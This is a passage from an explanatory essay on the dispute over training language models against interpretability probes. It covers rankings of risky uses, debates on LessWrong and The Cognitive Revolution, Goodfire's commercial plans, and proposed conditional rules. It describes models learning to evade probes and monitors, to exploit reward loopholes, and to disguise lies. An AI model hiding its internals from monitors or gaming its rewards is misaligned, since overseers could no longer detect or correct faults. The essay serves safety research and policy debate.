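| Differentiating through a probe | Changes the activations that the probe reads | Training can turn a detected fault into a missed one without changing the text |
| Probe reward, read from the policy's own activations | Makes flagged answers less probable | It becomes more probable if it pays |
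| Probe reward, read from a frozen copy | Makes flagged answers less probable | It becomes more probable if it pays, but changes in the policy's activations can't help it |
| Filtering the training data | Removes flagged examples | The model learns from it as before |
| Repairing the training tasks | Removes opportunities for the faults that were found | It remains possible and rewarded |
| Rejecting a finished model | Stops the release | The model passes |

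In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda also includes methods such as concept ablation, which alter the activations during training and don't require judging any answer.

Zvi's rule is that developers must avoid the first three uses and should be sparing with the rest. Amodei is hesitant about the first three in production models and would also limit how often developers consult an audit. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026 that differentiating through a probe was an "extremely bad idea", but he defended a reward read from a frozen copy. Nanda doesn't rule out research on any of these uses and worries more about detectors that a developer keeps refitting during training. Kokotajlo's version of the rule doesn't depend on the ranking, only on whether a sufficiently different test remains.

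Nobody in the dispute wants to forbid the last use, and few people defend the first. Yet when the researchers in Zurich and Tübingen differentiated through probes, their models behaved better and new probes could still read the models' activations. This worked only when the researchers kept updating the probes, which is the practice Nanda distrusts. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guess about risk, but the experiments don't entirely support it.

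The forbidden uses are hard to define by their mechanism, because an ordinary reward model works much like a probe on the last layer. A ban on rewards computed from activations would forbid the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences. RLFR is especially similar to that method, since its probes read a network separate from the policy, as a reward model's scoring layer normally does. One difference is that developers train a reward model's whole network and not only its scoring layer, but that doesn't explain why probes would be dangerous and reward models harmless.

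The commenter who pointed out the similarity argued that years of training against reward models had not badly harmed interpretability, so probe rewards probably wouldn't either. Researchers have indeed fitted working probes to chat models trained this way. But those reward models scored how much people would like an answer, so their record is weak evidence about the effects of rewarding a model for appearing honest to a lie probe.

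A prohibition could instead be defined by the purpose of the training. Nanda guesses that training on internals to improve a model's abilities would damage auditing much less than training on them to make it safe. He has no objection to using a probe to stop a model from cluttering its code with error-handling statements, or to adapt the model to a user's language and culture. He is less sure about reward hacking, which he considers a matter of both ability and safety, because suppressing it might make deception in general harder to detect. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, similarly told The Cognitive Revolution that he would not currently recommend these techniques for making a model less deceptive, and that there may be some faults nobody should ever use them to fix.

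This limit is sensible for now, but it rules out the uses that make the research attractive to Nanda, such as training a model to act for the right reasons. The closer a detector comes to measuring those reasons, the more an auditor would want to keep it out of training.

### Does a probe in the reward teach a model to hide?

*The Obfuscation Atlas* claims that a probe penalty adds no pressure on a model to disguise its activations if the penalty enters the policy gradient only through the reward. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "simply wrong". Its author compares the idea to noticing that a model is exploiting part of the loss and moving that part into reinforcement learning, where the model exploits it more slowly.

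A commenter objects that including a probe in the reward optimises the policy and affects the activations only indirectly. The post's author replies that the activations are just as much a part of the policy, and that training will reinforce any answer that earns more reward and avoids detection by the probe.

The response to this is an example from linear algebra. Successive layers of the model share activations h. Suppose we multiply every weight matrix that writes to h by an invertible matrix A, and every matrix that reads from h by the inverse of A. The activations change from h to Ah, so a probe that computed w · h now computes w · Ah and may give a very different score. But the layers that read the activations undo the change, so the model writes the same text with the same probabilities. Since log π(y|x) hasn't changed, a policy gradient that treats the probe's score as a constant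 does not favour the new activations.

The example and the author's point about reinforcement are both correct. The example shows that nothing pushes the activations for a *given* answer away from the probe, while the author worries that the probe will become less reliable by the end of training. So far this is a disagreement about the words "policy" and "pressure".

The dispute depends partly on a factual question, how quickly rare evasions spread. Suppose a probe is so good that only one answer in 10,000 contains a lie that it misses. The author argues that reinforcement learning would still find such lies, because it teaches models to do things they could not have done in 10,000 attempts beforehand. In a run the size of Goodfire's, with nearly 12 million responses, about 1,200 would contain a missed lie even if the rate never rose. Before training, exploitation of the loophole in Wong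 and colleagues' programming tasks was only nine times as common as these missed lies, and the model learned to exploit it in every run without a monitor.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (March 2026) is optimistic about using interpretability in training. It predicts that future alignment methods will look like "training on interp", because training on outputs can't distinguish a model with good goals from one that has learned to produce good outputs for other reasons. The paper considers editing unwanted goals out of a network by hand better but far too difficult, which leaves training guided by what interpretability can detect.

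The author accepts Yudkowsky's argument but says it does not settle how much of the improvement is real and how much is concealment. Suppose the model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so nearly everything training reinforces is honest work. If 99 per cent of the unflagged answers are honest and 1 per cent are missed hacks, and both are equally easy to learn, the author expects training to promote honesty much faster than evasion.

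This holds only if honest answers and missed hacks earn the same reward. In the earlier worked example, honest work earned 0.6 and unnoticed cheating earned 1.0. If those rewards apply to the 99 honest answers and the one missed hack, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of missed hacks to honest answers by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. Missed hacks then make up about 36 per cent of the unflagged answers, or about 97 per cent at β = 0.05. If honest work also earned 1.0, their share would stay at 1 per cent.

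So the argument suits a task like RLFR, where hallucinating earned no reward, better than programming problems the model can't solve honestly. The post also cites an experiment in which a probe penalty was very effective against reward hacking, apparently the 2025 study by Wong, Engels and Nanda. But in their larger study the next year, most runs with a standard probe penalty still ended in cheating. The author concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence trying to defeat the probe.

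Another LessWrong post, *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to …*, suggests that the outcome depends on how well a model can disguise a concept without impairing its own reasoning, and on how strongly training favours having the concept. If so, people who generalise from different tasks will reach opposite conclusions even if they all read the evidence correctly.

There is little evidence from long training runs, and more would help settle the dispute. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review from Aether Research, *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that probe penalties changed the activations no more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. With strong enough probe and KL penalties, all four models learned to work honestly, and they passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat. The sceptical post objects that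 these experiments involved hardly any reinforcement learning. McGrath says that Goodfire never saw its probe subverted, but that the model became "a bit incoherent" when they trained it too hard, and that they stopped at that point. Such a run can't show what would have happened to the probe with more training.

### Are internals a special case?

Nanda's main argument against a prohibition is that it would be inconsistent. Developers can't reward good intentions directly, so all training rewards some measurable stand-in for them, and every stand-in can diverge from what the developer wanted. People accept this risk when they train on behaviour, so Nanda calls rejecting it only for a model's internals an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a standard that nobody applies to other practices. He thinks that whether internals are worse to train on than behaviour depends on facts that researchers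 haven't established.

One commenter objected that a developer who trains on a model's activations has nothing deeper in the model left to check. On this view, internals need protection because they are the scarcest independent evidence, regardless of how good a training target they are.

Nanda replies that this argument relies heavily on the term "held out detector". Interpretability includes many techniques, and some may survive when others break. If linear probes break, non-linear ones may still work, and if all probes for one concept fail, probes for others may be fine. Perhaps everything is fragile, he says, but he is afraid of making a promising field taboo because of "a bunch of ungrounded assumptions".

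That part of the exchange is about facts, since experiments can measure which detectors fail together. What developers should do in the meantime is a separate question. The commenter thinks AI companies invert the burden of proof by assuming a technique causes no concealment until somebody proves that it does. As evidence, the commenter says that Anthropic originally optimised against chains of thought, and that OpenAI had to produce a whole paper to show that doing so causes concealment. The commenter adds that OpenAI still does it through deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules, without showing that this method avoids the problem.

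Nanda thinks it would be easy to find out whether a technique causes concealment. Even if Goodfire never checked, another group could, and he would probably assign the work to a junior researcher. But he wants critics to also show either that the technique fails at its job and has only broken the evaluation, or that the tool it breaks is useful. The chain of thought easily meets the second condition, because people can read it. In February 2026 he wrote that researchers hadn't yet shown that tools using a model's internals do anything important, apart from probes that detect misuse.

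This last point is weaker now that OpenAI has made probes the first stage of the system that monitors its frontier training runs. Those probes may contribute little, but a company that trained against them would be tampering with a monitoring tool that is in use.

Where the burden of proof belongs depends on which mistake is worse. A mistaken ban deprives developers of a way to correct faults that behaviour doesn't reveal, while mistakenly allowing the practice could leave them with a dangerous model that passes every test. People who expect most models to turn out well will worry less about the second mistake, because a weakened interpretability test would have fewer bad models to miss. Those who expect most to turn out badly have a reason to protect the test, but they also have a reason to want better training, since rejecting models achieves little when nearly all of them are misaligned.

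A commenter on the Aether review treats detectors as a limited supply that developers use up by training on them. In this view, training on the chain of thought might be worthwhile if other reliable monitors remain, and the main danger is an irresponsible developer training on all of them. This position is compatible with parts of both sides' arguments, but it assumes that someone tracks which monitors have not been trained on.

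### Would published research reach frontier training?

Some critics object to researching these methods as well as using them. Nanda supposes they believe that the methods would probably do harm in frontier training and that publishing them makes this sufficiently likely. He mainly disputes the second belief. Large companies have highly optimised training systems, and he expected that changing them to use model internals would be such a "massive pain" that no company would do it without serious political will and the prospect of major gains.

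The commenter who put the work at a few days argued that a probe uses so little memory and computation that it should not disturb the rest of the system, and that refitting it regularly would not be especially hard. Companies are also short of feedback for reinforcement learning, and another commenter said they were throwing all kinds of things into the later stages of training. Nanda conceded that using a probe's score as a reward would be "only fairly annoying rather than very annoying". He still expected companies to resist, because training is delicate and a failure is very expensive.

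Later events support the commenters' view of the engineering. OpenAI now runs probes during all its frontier reinforcement learning, so at least one company has worked out how to read activations at that scale. Sending the scores to the reward function would take further work, but probably much less than Nanda had in mind. The cost of computing does not seem to be an obstacle either, since Goodfire's reward system cost $3,800 for most of a run. The remaining obstacles are that the gain would have to be large and that the people responsible for an expensive run are reluctant to use the technique.

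If the barrier is low, the case for discouraging research is weaker in one respect. A company could try probe rewards without reading anything by Goodfire or Nanda, and it would then be better off knowing how those rewards fail. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, made this point about OpenAI's 2025 paper, which warned other developers about a mistake they might have made unknowingly. Nanda goes further and expects to learn something useful about safety even from research that aims only at better performance. Neither argument applies to research that makes the methods more profitable without testing how they affect detectors.

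### The dispute over Goodfire

In February 2026 these worries centred on Goodfire, which had just published McGrath's essay on intentional design and announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. McGrath writes that Goodfire wants methods that improve with more computing power, so that its work is "relevant to the frontier". On 6 February, Benson (2026) asked LessWrong readers in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* whether the company was properly managing the risks of what looked like the Most Forbidden Technique.

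Nanda's post was partly a response to such criticism, but one critic told him that he had misunderstood it. The critic's complaint was that Goodfire planned to sell frontier companies help with training on model internals. Nanda doubted this. He thought there were only about five potential customers and that each could work out the method for itself, so he didn't expect any of them to pay more than about $25 million. He thought companies that adapt open models were a likelier market. In another comment, he wrote that training on internals was one of several directions at Goodfire and not crucial to its profits, and that McGrath had confirmed this.

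The critic wasn't sure where Goodfire would find the profits to justify such a valuation, other than from guided training. Goodfire appeared to market guided training as a core part of its product, and people who knew the company had said it mattered a great deal to sales.

The critic also put the question to McGrath directly in *themanxloiner's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread. McGrath apparently replied that he would endorse such a technique in a risky setting like a frontier training run only after finding "a strong solution to the train/test issue". The critic called this a substantial update and supported research into how large the effects are, but still found it hard to trust the company, citing its commercial focus and alleging that it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret.

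On The Cognitive Revolution the following month, McGrath was asked what he would do if Anthropic called him in. He said that his first principle would be "first, do no harm", and that he would not want to disrupt Anthropic's plan to use interpretability as a test set. He said Goodfire's understanding was not yet good enough for a frontier run, though he thought it could improve quite fast. Before such a run, he would want serious auditing games, in which investigators look for a fault that someone has planted in a model, to confirm that auditors could do at least as well on models trained with the technique as on models trained without it.

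Balsam added that Goodfire has a commercial reason to be careful. It also sells guardrails that monitor a client's model while it runs, so a training method that destroyed monitorability would destroy part of Goodfire's business. This incentive is real but narrow, because it protects the probes that Goodfire sells more than it protects an auditing tool that another company relies on.

Both men said that Goodfire was holding back some of its results. McGrath gave commercial and safety reasons. On safety, he said that a company exploring a possibly dangerous method should leave itself "a line of retreat" and not publish every step before it knows where they lead. That policy is defensible, but it means that outsiders have to take Goodfire's word for how the unpublished methods perform, and whether they should is what they are arguing about.

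According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, by July Goodfire had announced a private beta of Silico, its platform for training language models, and a reproduction of RLFR on that platform. People on Twitter joked in response that someone had finally built the Most Forbidden Technique. The critic was evidently right that Goodfire would sell this kind of training. But a platform for other companies' models also fits Nanda's guess about the market, and it isn't evidence that a frontier developer uses the method.

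McGrath and the critic disagree mostly about whether a company that earns money from the method can be trusted to decide when the conditions for using it have been met. They disagree little about what probes do, and both want to preserve a separate test and favour more research.

### Rules with conditions

Several people have proposed to allow training on interpretability under conditions. One LessWrong proposal from 2025 would let a developer do it only once, at the end. The reasoning comes from natural selection. If a robot moved the angriest half of humanity far away whenever the population grew too large, judging anger by activity in one brain region, people would eventually evolve to be angry in a region that it didn't measure. If it did this once and evolution then stopped, the people who remained would really be calmer. The proposal therefore has three parts:

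1. The developer does no training for ability during or after training on interpretability.
2. It evaluates the model from before that stage, and trusts the new model no more than the old one.
3. It makes the old model as widely available as the new one.

The author would also run both models side by side in high-stakes work, so that anyone could catch misconduct by studying the old model. The plan depends on the company shutting down both models if the old one misbehaves, and the author doubts that it would.

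The analogy fits rejecting finished models better than it fits training. A single stage of training can consist of hundreds of updates, each of which selects among answers that earlier updates have shaped. OpenAI's model learned to evade its monitor within one run. That run also rewarded passing the tests, which the first condition would forbid, so the experiment doesn't refute the proposal. But if the detector were the only source of reward, a model could satisfy it by writing evasive or useless answers, and the developer would have no later stage to repair the damage.

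Others disagree about the timing. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that every held-out test becomes less useful as models learn whatever it can teach, so developers should train on a test once it has almost no value left as a check. The post itself favors training on interpretability near the beginning, because good motives acquired early may persist and a smarter model is harder to correct. Training early is the opposite of the 2025 proposal, and no experiment seems to have compared the two.

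The Aether review would apply the name "Most Forbidden Technique" only to methods that break its conditions. It adopts Kokotajlo's red line, so developers would have to know how closely the measures they train on are related to those they keep for evaluation.

All these rules depend on facts about training that are normally secret:

| Rule | What the developer would have to disclose | What an outsider could check |
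|---|---|---|
| No detector in the reward | The inputs and formula of every reward | Little without the training code and records |
| Train on interpretability once, at the end | The order of the training stages, and the earlier model | The earlier model's behaviour, but not whether more training followed |
| Keep a sufficiently different test | Which measures it trained on, which it kept, and how they fail together | The relation between measures on open models; on a closed one, only with access to activations and earlier versions |
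| No frontier use until audits work as well as before | Audit results for models trained with and without the method | The audits themselves, given both models and a planted fault |

The 2025 proposal is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they could test the earlier model without the company's cooperation. But they would need some proof that it was the immediate predecessor of the new one. Kokotajlo's rule requires the evidence that is hardest to obtain, and full disclosure could undermine the rule, because a held-out test that a company publishes in detail may end up in the training data of later models.

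Outsiders can get the kind of records needed to check compliance with any of these rules. Apollo's team at OpenAI, for example, can see training data and records of interventions. Without such access, even a developer's honest statement may be wrong, as Anthropic and OpenAI both learned when they discovered that they had accidentally exposed chains of thought to their graders.

The finished model is a poor substitute for the records. An outsider with its weights could check whether existing lie probes still worked, but the result wouldn't prove whether the developer had followed the rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning made such probes fail in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, and in RLFR the monitoring probes still worked after training on other probes.
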